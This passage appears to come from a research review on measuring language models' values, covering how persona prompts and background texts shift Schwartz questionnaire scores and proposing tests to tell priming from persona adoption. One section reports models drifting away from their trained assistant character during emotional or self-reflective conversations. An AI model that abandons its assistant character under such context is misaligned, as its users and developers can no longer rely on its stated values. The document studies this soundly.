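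The personas also changed the model's answers about related values. Personas that did not value stimulation or self-direction gave answers similar to those of the tradition, conformity and security personas, as the value circle predicts. The match was poorer when Hyland and colleagues compared centred scores with the median profile of people in 49 cultural groups. Even the persona that valued security scored below that median on societal security.

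The researchers asked the model how well each statement reflected the personality "given to you", so the scores mainly show that the model could follow a description. The descriptions were uneven because the researchers selected the words with a dictionary database and a measure of text similarity. The reversed power persona was characterised by "weakness, knowledge, fairy", yet its power scores still fell, so the name of the value may have caused most of the drop. With the reversed achievement persona, which included "incapable" and "stupid", the model gave nearly every portrait one of the two lowest ratings. This is a general change in how the model used the scale, and centring would remove most of it.

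*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports effect sizes that are easier to interpret, though they concern political views. Seven open models took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 fictional people, then took it again with a political label added to each description. The label "right-authoritarian" moved Llama 3.1 70B by 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social axis. These shifts were 2.9 and 4.3 standard deviations, based on the spread between personas.

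Persona labels didn't always move scores in the intended direction. "Left-libertarian" moved Qwen2.5 7B 2.8 points to the economic right, and it also moved two other small models right. An explicit persona is still the best available standard for judging how far stating who the respondent is can move the scores, but that standard has to be measured separately for each model.

### Stable averages can hide different respondents

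Other research seems to show that personas have little effect on a model's answers. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* reports that seven models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, kept consistent value orientations across role-plays. Each model answered the 57-portrait form and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 200 people with random ages, religions, jobs and other attributes. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option.

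Two results in the paper look like strong evidence of stability. The values ranked in nearly the same order with and without personas, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Average answers from three separate sets of 200 personas also correlated at about 0.99 or higher.

But both results are based on averages over many personas, which can stay the same when individual personas move in opposite directions. Three random sets of 200 people should have similar averages even if every individual is different. The high correlations therefore don't show that a particular persona leaves the value profile unchanged.

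The paper's breakdown by religion shows that a persona's background can affect some values more than others. In the three models with the necessary data, the average score for tradition was 2.48 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Religion had a larger effect on tradition ($d$ = 1.42) than on universalism ($d$ = 0.32), while a persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. The researchers call this selective permeability and suggest that training reinforces some values more than others. They also warn that the model may just be reproducing a stereotype of Orthodox believers.

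On the moral questionnaire, personas similarly changed the distribution of answers about loyalty, authority and purity more than answers about harm and fairness. Background text about a procession mostly concerns tradition, one of the values that a persona shifts most easily. A study of benevolence, by contrast, might find no shift even if its background text had led the model to answer as a different persona.

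Later models are no harder to move. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the moral questionnaire to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, each playing 100 personas. They measured two kinds of variation on each question, which has a scale from 0 to 5:

- Susceptibility is the standard deviation between the average ratings of different personas, averaged over the questions. It ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 across models.
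- Robustness is the inverse of the standard deviation between repeated answers by the same persona. It was about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3 for the least robust models, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.30.

Even the least susceptible model varied more between personas than the noisiest model did between repeats, at least at the low temperature of 0.1 used here. Across models, the two kinds of variation were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly the same answers each time it played a given persona, but its answers changed about as much as other models' did when the persona changed. Consistent answers under one prompt are therefore not evidence that a model will resist a change of persona.

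Costa and colleagues found that robustness differed sharply between model families but susceptibility did not. They therefore suggest that pre-training determines susceptibility and later training determines robustness. This is a guess, because they tested finished models and did not compare any model before and after the later training.

A model's answers can also shift when the prompt changes its role without giving it a new character. Didenko and colleagues found that cultural value scores depended more on whether a model advised somebody or acted itself than on language, theme or temperature. The difference between the two roles was 0.071 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.461 for GigaChat 2 Max. Acting may lead a model to answer as somebody else, but it also changes what is at stake in the decision, so this result doesn't isolate that effect either.

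### How a few facts become a whole respondent

A background text seldom says enough about a person to determine 57 ratings, so a model that answers as that person has to infer the missing details. For example, a childhood in a village with an old procession makes some ages, faiths and attitudes more likely. GPT-4o mini made a similar inference in Gui and Toubia's shopping experiment, where it inferred an expiry date from a price.

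In the political experiment, models had to answer in character as fictional people, even on subjects unrelated to the person's description. One person was "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics", and the model had to answer questions about taxes and abortion as that coach. Without any added political label, the answers covered 14% to 35% of the political compass for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 37% to 49% for those with 70 billion or more. Some descriptions did have political content, such as one of an organisation that opposed water privatisation.

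Coverage exaggerates how much more the larger models move, because a few extreme personas among 200,000 can increase it. Llama 3.1 70B covered more of the map than Llama 3.1 8B, but its personas were on average no farther from the centre of the distribution (1.45 points, compared with 1.52). Bernardelle and colleagues also found that most of every model's answers stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the inferred personas kept much of the model's usual leaning.

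Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested the inference directly against real people. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, personality, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. The procedure had three steps:

1. Put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the system prompt.
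2. Have the model answer the other six questionnaires as that student, one item at a time.
3. Repeat this for all students and all seven starting questionnaires, then compare the resulting correlations with the human ones.

The study tested fourteen versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The larger ones reproduced much of the human pattern. In a check with 50 students, the correlations from Qwen 14B Instruct agreed with the human ones at 0.73 when the prompt named the questionnaires and at 0.75 when it didn't. The model therefore didn't need the questionnaires' names to infer how someone with given answers on one would answer another.

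Larger models also exaggerated the pattern. For each model, Hsu and colleagues fitted a line predicting the model's correlations from the human ones. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest Qwen model and 1.53 for Qwen 14B Instruct. With a slope of 1.5, a gap of 0.2 between two human correlations becomes a gap of 0.3 in the model. After a correction for measurement error in the human data, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still above 1, ranging from 1.19 to 1.39.

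The model would exaggerate correlations somewhat even if its guesses were as good as possible. Suppose empathy and life satisfaction correlate at 0.3 among people. With both in standard units, the best linear guess of a person's life satisfaction from empathy alone is 0.3 times their empathy. This guess correlates perfectly with empathy because it leaves out everything else that affects life satisfaction. Correcting for measurement error doesn't restore those other differences.

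The same thing could happen after a background text. A real villager who loves the procession may also seek out risk and novelty, but a respondent inferred from the procession alone is more likely to have the typical villager's whole profile, with high conformity and low stimulation. An implicit persona could therefore fit the value circle more closely than real people do. The exaggeration may differ in size, though, because none of the seven questionnaires measured Schwartz's values. A student's answers to between 5 and 28 items also give a model different information from a paragraph about a procession.

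### Prompted and unprompted values inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for differences between the routes. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares responses to the same user messages with and without a system prompt that tells the model to prioritise a value, and calls value expression without such a prompt "intrinsic".

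For each of Schwartz's ten values, a second model sorted the responses into those that expressed the value and those that did not. The researchers subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a direction, called a value vector. They did this separately for intrinsic and prompted responses.

To test what a vector did, they added it to the model's activations while the model answered Schwartz's portraits:

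$$\mathbf{a}^* = \mathbf{a} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{v}$ the value vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the intervention. They also removed from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as the other:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{int only}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{int}} - \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{int}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{prompt}}}{\mathbf{v}_{\text{prompt}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{prompt}}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{prompt}}$$

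The table shows how much each intervention raised the target value's score on the six-point scale in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, averaged over the ten values.

| Vector added | English | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.47 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +1.62 |

Removing the part that the two vectors share eliminates most of the intrinsic vector's effect but less than half of the prompted vector's. The shared part also seems to encode what the values mean. When Han and colleagues mapped the shared directions for all ten values, the map resembled Schwartz's circle, but a map of the differences between intrinsic and prompted vectors did not.

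For each of the ten values, the researchers subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. An instruction to hold any of these values therefore adds a similar component, which the researchers interpret as compliance with instructions. Adding this component made the model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which has little to do with values.

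Automated descriptions of individual neurons (single units in the network) also suggest that neurons specific to intrinsic achievement responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, even if the text didn't name achievement. Neurons specific to prompted values responded more to explicit definitions and keywords. A background text gives no instruction and need not name a value, so it may work more like an intrinsic value than a prompted one.

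That remains a hypothesis, because the experiment compared prompts with and without value instructions and used no background primes. The user messages in the intrinsic condition were also relevant to Schwartz's values, so "intrinsic" responses could still depend on the topic. The researchers chose the strength and location of the intervention partly by its effect on Schwartz's questionnaire, so the gains in the table are somewhat optimistic. The results are good evidence that explicit value instructions do more than activate the value's meaning, but they can't show whether a procession text makes the model answer as a villager.

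The Taiwanese study has a similar limit. A statistical model predicted students' scores on a questionnaire from Llama 8B Instruct's activations, recorded before Llama answered it, with an average correlation of 0.29. If the activations only preserved the answers given in the prompt, the statistical model could have learned by itself how those answers relate to the questionnaire scores. Hsu and colleagues don't claim to have found the causal path from the prompt to the inferred answers.

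### Leaving the default assistant

Developers train language models to answer as an AI assistant, and a model normally does so when its prompt doesn't give it a persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied how firmly models keep that character in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same set of questions as themselves and while playing each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For each character, they averaged the model's activations over its answers.

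The characters varied most along a dimension with roles like reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical figures at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultant end. The researchers subtracted the average of the characters from the average of the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position on it shows how close its current character is to the default.

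The models' positions changed during conversations even though nobody had told them to play a role. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near the default. They drifted away from it when a user described emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

This is the clearest evidence that context alone can change a model's character, but it is only part of what a value study needs. The drift happened over the course of conversations, and a single encyclopedia paragraph may not cause it. The axis also measures distance from the assistant persona, so a villager and a jazz critic could score the same. And a model might rate tradition higher while otherwise remaining an assistant.

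The results suggest that emotional background texts are the most likely to cause drift. A narrator who pleads with the reader to save the procession is closer to the emotional conversations, whereas a dry report on a council decision resembles a bounded task. The bare questionnaire is harder to classify because it is a structured task but asks the model to compare itself with people, which may invite some of the self-reflection that led to drift.

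### Whether priming and persona differ only in degree

Kovač and colleagues hold that every prompt induces some perspective. If they are right, there may be no sharp line between text that primes an answer and text that sets a persona. Even control conditions imply a character, such as "a neutral individual" or the default assistant.

The formula for the four routes separates a change of respondent from a change in how one respondent answers, but this separation depends on how finely we define respondents. If "an assistant that has just read about a procession" counts as a different respondent from "an assistant", even salience becomes a change of respondent. On a coarser definition, the assistant stays the same and only its answer changes. We can't determine which definition to use from ratings alone.

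A model can also adopt a role only partly. When Lu and colleagues told models to act as a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as language models. Shifting their activations away from the assistant made them more likely to adopt the role completely. The researchers therefore scored full role-play separately from partial role-play, in which a model shows some of a character's traits but still identifies as an AI.

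Han and colleagues found an extra component in prompted values, which suggests that explicit instructions differ from primes in more than strength. That component doesn't help identify implicit personas. Nobody instructs the model to adopt an implicit persona, so the model could answer as one without showing the component.

The degree view is a convincing account of how models respond to prompts, but the distinction is still useful. A villager persona comes with an age, a faith, a family and opinions on matters the text never mentioned, while an assistant influenced by reading about a custom needs none of these. The more of these unstated attributes change along with the tradition score, the less sense it makes to treat the answers as coming from the same respondent.

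Researchers can therefore decide before the study what has to stay the same. If the claim is about an AI assistant, a partial shift towards answering as a villager weakens it, even if the model never says that it grew up in the county. If the claim is only that the procession text changes the ratings in a particular product, it can hold however the change came about.

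## Tests that separate priming from persona framing

To make a claim about an assistant's values, a researcher needs evidence that the model was still answering as the assistant after it read the background text. The ratings alone don't provide this, but the researcher can add prompts for which priming and persona framing predict different results. If the text only primed the assistant, the shift in ratings should depend on the text's facts or topic. If the text led the model to answer as a persona, the shift should depend on who seems to be speaking and extend to that person's other views.

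These five tests are proposals. Published experiments support parts of the reasoning behind them, but none of those experiments applied any of the tests to cases where the right answer was known.

### Changing the speaker or the facts

Four short texts are enough for two of the tests. Each has one sentence about the speaker and one with the information.

| | Procession | Drains |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | I have lived in this county all my life. The council will decide this year whether to continue the harvest procession. | I have lived in this county all my life. The council will decide this year whether to continue the drain inspections. |
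| Visitor | I came to this county last week for work. The council will decide this year whether to continue the harvest procession. | I came to this county last week for work. The council will decide this year whether to continue the drain inspections. |

The speaker test compares the rows. Persona framing predicts a higher tradition score after the resident's texts than after the visitor's, even when the resident's text is about drains. The facts test compares the columns. Priming predicts a higher score after the texts about the procession than after those about drains, even when the visitor is the speaker.

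Suppose the centred tradition score is higher than after the visitor's drain text by 0.15 after the visitor's procession text, 0.30 after the resident's drain text and 0.50 after the resident's procession text. Changing the speaker from visitor to resident then adds about 0.33 on average, and changing the topic from drains to the procession adds about 0.18. This would favour a persona but would not rule out some priming.

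A speaker effect can arise even if the model hasn't adopted a persona. "I" in a user message normally refers to the user, so the model may be tailoring its answers to a user it takes to be a resident. Introducing the text as a letter in a local newspaper separates the speaker from the user, but it may also make the model less likely to answer as the speaker.

The model may also trust one speaker more than another. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 topics and varied the stated source. Without a source, the models largely agreed with one another. When the prompt attributed the statements to Chinese authors, agreement scores fell in all four models, and DeepSeek's model showed the largest drop. These scores measure how a model judges a text, not what it values, but they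 show that a speaker's identity can affect the model's judgments even if it never answers as that speaker.

An effect of the facts is ambiguous too, because news about a procession can itself suggest a local respondent. Longer texts make the problem worse. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models read up to 80,000 words of publications by conservative or progressive figures. Before and after reading, the models chose between supporting and opposing positions on 51 political questions. The share of answers that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt even without the reading. The other changes could have come from the arguments in the texts or from the writers' recognisable outlooks.

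### Comparing the model's own answer with a forecast

In the forecast test, the model reads the procession text and then answers one of three questions about each portrait:

> How much is this person like you?
>
> How do you think a resident of this county would answer?
>
> How do you think a typical reader of this text would answer?

Each question needs a separate conversation. Otherwise the model may keep its forecast close to its own answer, or deliberately make the two different.

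In the earlier invented example, the average tradition rating could have risen from 3.1 to 3.4 because there were more villager answers or because the assistant became slightly more traditional. More villager answers would add ratings of 5, while a change in the assistant would turn many of its 3s into 4s. To tell which happened, the researcher has to look at the distribution of ratings as well as the average.

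Priming is more plausible if the model's forecast for a typical reader also rises by 0.3 after the procession text, matching the shift in its own answer. However, the forecast may be for a reader who lives in the county.

A portrait is informative only if the model's forecast of a resident's answer differs from the assistant's usual answer. If the model already rates kindness as highly as it predicts a resident would, its answer will match the forecast with or without a resident persona. Partial role-play can also produce 4s, so an increase in 4s doesn't rule out a persona.

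### A published comparison of framings

The nearest published example of the forecast test is a paper from the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. They used 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico, and four kinds of prompt:

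- language only, with no country named
- user's country, such as "I am from Jordan"
- persona, such as "Answer as if you are from Jordan"
- forecast, such as "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

This gave 21,008 responses, one for each combination of model, question, language-country pair and prompt. Without repeats, it is hard to tell how much the answers would have varied by chance.

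The researchers compared each response $R$ with the model's answer $B$ to the plain English question and with the distribution $H$ of answers from matching survey respondents. With $d$ for a distance between 0 and 1, they calculated

$$\text{shift} = d(R,B), \qquad \text{alignment} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

A positive alignment means the prompt moved the answer closer to the survey respondents' answers. The table gives the average shift, with alignment in brackets.

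| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.166 (0.007) | 0.193 (0.031) | 0.261 (0.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.150 (0.018) | 0.192 (0.019) | 0.209 (0.019) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.168 (0.038) | 0.216 (0.059) | 0.238 (0.075) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 (−0.034) | 0.169 (−0.007) | 0.216 (0.020) | 0.255 (0.034) |

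In every model, the forecast prompt shifted the answers most, followed by the persona and then the user's country. The forecast prompt also gave the best alignment in three of the four models. Forecasts aligned better than personas in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen, and in 7 for Claude. Gemini's average leaves out many questions because Gemini gave a usable forecast only 79% of the time.

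The alignment figures look small partly because each one compares a single answer with a whole population. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, a model that switches from no to yes has a shift of 1 but an alignment of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. Low alignment can therefore reflect disagreement among people as well as a poor forecast.

The largest gains were on religion. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in institutions in India and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Forecasts also helped more for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India than for Britain, Canada and the United States, where all three of Qwen's forecast alignments were negative. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian or Hindi forecast less well in those languages than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than subtle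 ones. A village whose views are close to the assistant's usual outlook would likewise be a poor choice for the forecast test.

The gap between the persona and forecast prompts is the most useful result for a study of background text. With an explicit persona, the average shift was only 74% to 92% as large as with a forecast. A model's own answers can therefore shift less than its forecast of residents' answers, even when it is answering as a resident. The averages also don't show whether the two prompts produced the same answers to the same questions.

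The study doesn't validate the forecast test. Its prompts named a country directly instead of giving a news paragraph from which the model had to infer a respondent. The forecast prompt also ended with an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view", so it requested both another person's answer and the model's own.

### Items the text does not bear on

In the unrelated-items test, the researcher asks whether the model agrees with statements on other subjects, such as "Moving abroad for a better job is usually worth it", after the procession and gravel texts. An implicit persona should move the answers towards a villager's, since a villager has opinions on these subjects too, while priming by the procession's facts or topic should not change the answers.

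The choice of items largely determines what the test can show:

1. Ask raters who don't know the hypothesis which items the text bears on, and remove those items.
2. Ask the remaining items with an explicit villager persona, and keep the ones on which its answers clearly differ from the assistant's.
3. Compare the answers to those items after new procession and gravel texts, counting movement towards the villager's answer as positive.

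The expected shift may be small. If the villager and the assistant differ by one point on an item, and the share of villager answers rises from 5% to 20%, the average moves by only 0.15 points. A study with ten unmatched texts per condition could easily miss that, so a non-significant result is weak evidence against a persona.

Giving a model a persona also doesn't give it a complete set of opinions. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) had four models role-play 564 Americans who had rated 64 controversial statements. The Americans' opinions formed nine largely separate clusters, including one about ghosts and one about partisan politics. The prompts gave each person's demographics and, in some conditions, one of that person's opinions, from either the same cluster as the test statements or a different one. The table shows the average error on a scale from −3 to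 3.

| Model | Demographics only | Plus an opinion from the same cluster | Plus an opinion from another cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

An opinion from the same cluster made every model more accurate, but one from another cluster didn't help any of them much. Distant items may therefore show no movement towards a persona's views even when the prompt explicitly assigns that persona. A good imitation would show the same pattern, because the clusters are nearly unrelated in people. However, answers can change even when the error doesn't. Llama's answers must have changed, because its error rose by 0.25 with an opinion from another cluster.

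In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) studied the same problem with traits instead of opinions. They gave five models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics and examined traits that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In Qwen 2.5 32B, a sad persona came across as more introverted and less conscientious than a happy one, and an economist as more introverted than the other occupations. When no stereotype applied, models often defaulted to being happy, agreeable and conscientious. A model that implicitly adopts a villager persona might therefore still give the assistant's usual answers wherever it has no stereotype of villagers.

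The test can also give a false positive if raters miss an indirect connection. For example, a procession may bring to mind community, which may then make moving abroad seem less attractive. Items unrelated to both the topic and its neighbours on the value circle are safer, but a persona may also have the least influence on them.

### Comparing the shift with an explicit persona

In the profile test, the researcher measures how much each value shifts with the background text and with an explicit prompt such as "Answer as a person who lives in a small county and walks in its harvest procession." If the text makes the model answer as this person in some extra share of runs, each value should move by that share of its shift under the explicit prompt. Priming need not shift the values in these proportions.

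Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same direction, can check this. With $a_v$ for the text's shift on value $v$ and $p_v$ for the persona's,

$$\cos(a,p) = \frac{\sum_v a_v p_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v a_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v p_v^2}}$$

In this invented example, the researcher subtracts the average of the four value groups from each score, so each row of shifts sums to zero.

| Prompt | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Cosine with persona |
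|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.70 | +0.10 | 1 |
| Prime A | +0.40 | −0.05 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Prime B | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.35 |

For Prime A, the sum of the products is 0.32 + 0.01 + 0.245 + 0 = 0.575. The profile lengths, which are the square roots in the formula, are 0.534 for Prime A and 1.086 for the persona, so Prime A's shift is about half as strong. The cosine is 0.575/(0.534 × 1.086), or about 0.99. Prime B's shift is nearly as large as Prime A's, with a length of 0.469, but it mainly lowers self-transcendence and doesn't lower openness.

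The facts in Prime A's text could move any reader in the same direction, so its result is weaker evidence for a persona than it looks. For example, after reading that a custom holds a county together, the assistant might rate conservation higher and openness lower without answering as a villager.

Two sets of four scores can also easily have a high cosine similarity when each set sums to zero. A shift of +0.3 on conservation and −0.3 on openness, with no other change, has a cosine of 0.98 with the persona. The value circle predicts roughly this pattern for almost any text that favours tradition. If a text raises only the conservation score, by 0.4, centring turns the shift into +0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which still has a cosine of 0.85 with the persona.

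Using all nineteen values makes an accidental match less likely. Another check is to leave out the values that the text directly concerns and see whether the others still match. Other personas need testing too, because Hyland and colleagues found that personas defined by different values can have similar profiles. A profile that matches a villager's may match a cautious accountant's just as well.

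Noise can also make the persona and procession shifts match. If the researcher subtracts the same gravel scores from the persona and procession scores, any error in the gravel scores affects both shifts. Even if neither prompt has any effect, the two shifts would correlate at 0.5 when all three sets of scores are equally noisy. The researcher can avoid this by using half of the gravel texts for the persona comparison and the other half for the procession comparison.

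### Asking the model who answered

Asking the model "Who were you answering as?" is an unreliable test because the question implies that it was answering as somebody, and the model can pick a likely candidate from the text. It might name a villager even if the villager had no effect on its ratings, or call itself an AI assistant because that is its usual reply. If each portrait has its own conversation, researchers also have to ask the question separately after every rating.

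A better option is to ask for a short reason with each rating and have a judge classify the reasons without knowing the condition. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a scale that could be adapted for this:

- 0: the model identifies as itself, shows no sign of the role and refuses to answer
- 1: the model identifies as itself and shows no sign of the role, but tries to answer
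- 2: the model identifies as itself but has some attributes of the role
- 3: the model fully plays the role

The share of replies in each category is more useful than an average, because scores of 0 and 1 differ only in whether the model refuses. The researcher also has to tell the judge which role to look for, and an implicit persona may not be the one the researcher expects. Asking for reasons may change the ratings, so part of the study should ask for ratings alone.

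Adding "Answer as yourself" to the prompt has a different weakness, because the line itself can change the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a similar effect. Reminding models that they were taking a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. An instruction to accept each statement's premise raised scores in 18 of 48 comparisons and lowered them in 15, with no clear change in the rest. A model that is continuing a first-person story as a villager may also take "yourself" to mean the villager.

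The line should therefore follow the text in half the procession runs and half the gravel runs. If the procession text raises the tradition score by 0.30 over gravel without the line and by 0.10 with it, the line reduces the shift by 0.20. This is consistent with a persona, but also with an assistant that took the line as a hint to ignore the text.

### Reading the results together

Before relying on these tests, a researcher can try some of them on an artificial mixture, with 20% of runs from an explicit villager prompt and 80% from the gravel texts. The unrelated-items and profile tests, with a differently worded persona for comparison, should detect the villager. If they don't, a negative result after the procession text is little evidence against a persona. A case of pure priming is harder to construct, because no instruction can guarantee that the model stays in its assistant role.

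The table lists the conclusion each pattern supports, assuming the shifts are larger than noise and the portraits have kept their meaning.

| Result pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The shift depends on the facts, whoever reports them, and any change on sensitive unrelated items is too small to matter | Priming is the better explanation, though a weak or partial persona is still possible |
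| The shift depends on the speaker, even when the text is about drains, and unrelated items move towards the speaker's expected views | An implicit persona is the better explanation, so the shift should not be reported as a change in the assistant's values |
| The speaker matters in a direct message but not in a quoted letter | Tailoring to the user is plausible, but quotation may also have weakened a persona |
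| The model's own answers and its forecast for a typical reader rise together, while the resident forecast stays well above both | The shift fits a text that would influence most readers, but partial role-play is still possible |
| The value profile matches an explicit persona, and the other tests are unclear | The text moves scores in that persona's direction, but who answered is unknown |
| The value profile matches none of several explicit personas | Those personas are unlikely to explain the whole shift, but an untested one might |
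| "Answer as yourself" removes the shift | The shift depends on the instructions, and a persona is one possible reason |
| The tests conflict or their intervals are wide | The text changed the ratings, but the cause is unresolved |

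## Checking whether the shift appears outside the questionnaire

If reading about a harvest procession made a model care more about tradition, its responses to some everyday requests should also change, and ratings and stated opinions can't show whether they do. For example, if a user asked whether to skip their family's New Year dinner, the model should be somewhat more likely to recommend going.

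### Items that reveal what they measure

A portrait of someone who follows the customs of their religion or family fairly obviously measures tradition. A model can infer this from the wording and give the rating that seems expected. After a text about a procession, it may give a higher rating even if its advice about the dinner stays the same.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tests this recognition directly. Seven models read an item and the definition of a value or trait, then judged whether the item measured it. Their average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, was 0.69 for the 40-portrait form and 0.83 for a 44-item personality questionnaire, but only 0.09 for real user requests paired with possible replies. One of these items, about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, relates to agreeableness but contains no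 word that indicates that trait.

A model's ability to recognise a value may not affect how it rates an item. The researchers therefore rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the intended traits explained 49% of the variation in item scores before the rewording and 24% after it, and the share fell in all eight models tested. In the 40-portrait form, the share fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five models (p = 0.078).

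Recognition therefore probably explains some of the consistency in value ratings, though the evidence is stronger for personality. Rewriting the items could also have lowered consistency by making some of them poorer measures.

Training to follow instructions seems to make models rely more on obvious wording. In four pairs of models, the versions with this training had a higher share than their base versions on the original portraits (61% against 42%), but not on the rewritten ones (45% for both). The training effect was smaller on the rewritten portraits in every pair, although four pairs are too few for significance at the 5% level.

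### Running the same conditions on everyday requests

To check for a shift outside the questionnaire, a researcher can put the same background texts before ordinary requests.

1. Write requests in which the value could affect the reply, without naming the value or repeating the topic of the background text. The question about the New Year dinner is one for tradition.
2. Put each procession text and its gravel partner before the same requests, in the same position as in the questionnaire. Start a new conversation for each request.
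3. Add a condition with an explicit persona who cares a great deal about tradition. If even this doesn't change the replies, the requests are unlikely to detect a smaller shift.
4. Score the replies for tradition without knowing which text came first.
5. Calculate the shift in ratings and the shift in replies for each text pair, and compare them.

The model can choose between two prepared replies or write its own. Choices are easy to score, while free replies are closer to normal use but their scores depend on who assigns them. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations. Each configuration rated prepared replies separately, chose between them in both orders and wrote its own reply.

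The median correlation between a configuration's value profiles was 0.73 when they came from ratings and choices, but only 0.43 when they came from ratings and free answers. It was 0.04 when they came from the 40-portrait questionnaire and free answers. So changing the task can change the profile even when the situations stay the same.

Some of that may be a scoring problem. One automated scorer found no value in 47% of the free answers, while another found several values in 96% of them. Human annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 200 (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A comparison that needs no value scorer gives a clearer result. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The link between ratings and choices passed all of the researchers' checks in ten of those configurations.

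Ratings and choices have different units, but their shifts can be compared as percentages of the explicit persona's effect. Suppose the procession text raises the tradition rating by 0.3 points and the persona raises it by 1.5. The text's effect on ratings is then 20% of the persona's. If the text raises the share of tradition-friendly choices by 2 percentage points and the persona raises it by 20, the text's effect on choices is 10% of the persona's. Relative to the persona, the text affects choices half as much as ratings.

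The researcher can also check whether the text pairs that shift the ratings more also shift the replies more. With ten pairs, the correlation between the two shifts has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the average shifts will usually be more informative.

### Persona shifts in ratings and in replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also reports the closest published version of this comparison. It tests eight open models from the Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families on two Schwartz questionnaires and two personality questionnaires. The realistic material comes from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 requests from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies.

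For Value Portrait, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and had completed short value and personality questionnaires. A reply counted as expressing a value if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores on that value. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the replies for each value or trait, and compared the resulting ranking with the questionnaire ranking.

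| Rankings compared | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The models varied widely around the averages. The 40-portrait form's correlation with reply probabilities ranged from −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the reply probabilities than in the questionnaire.

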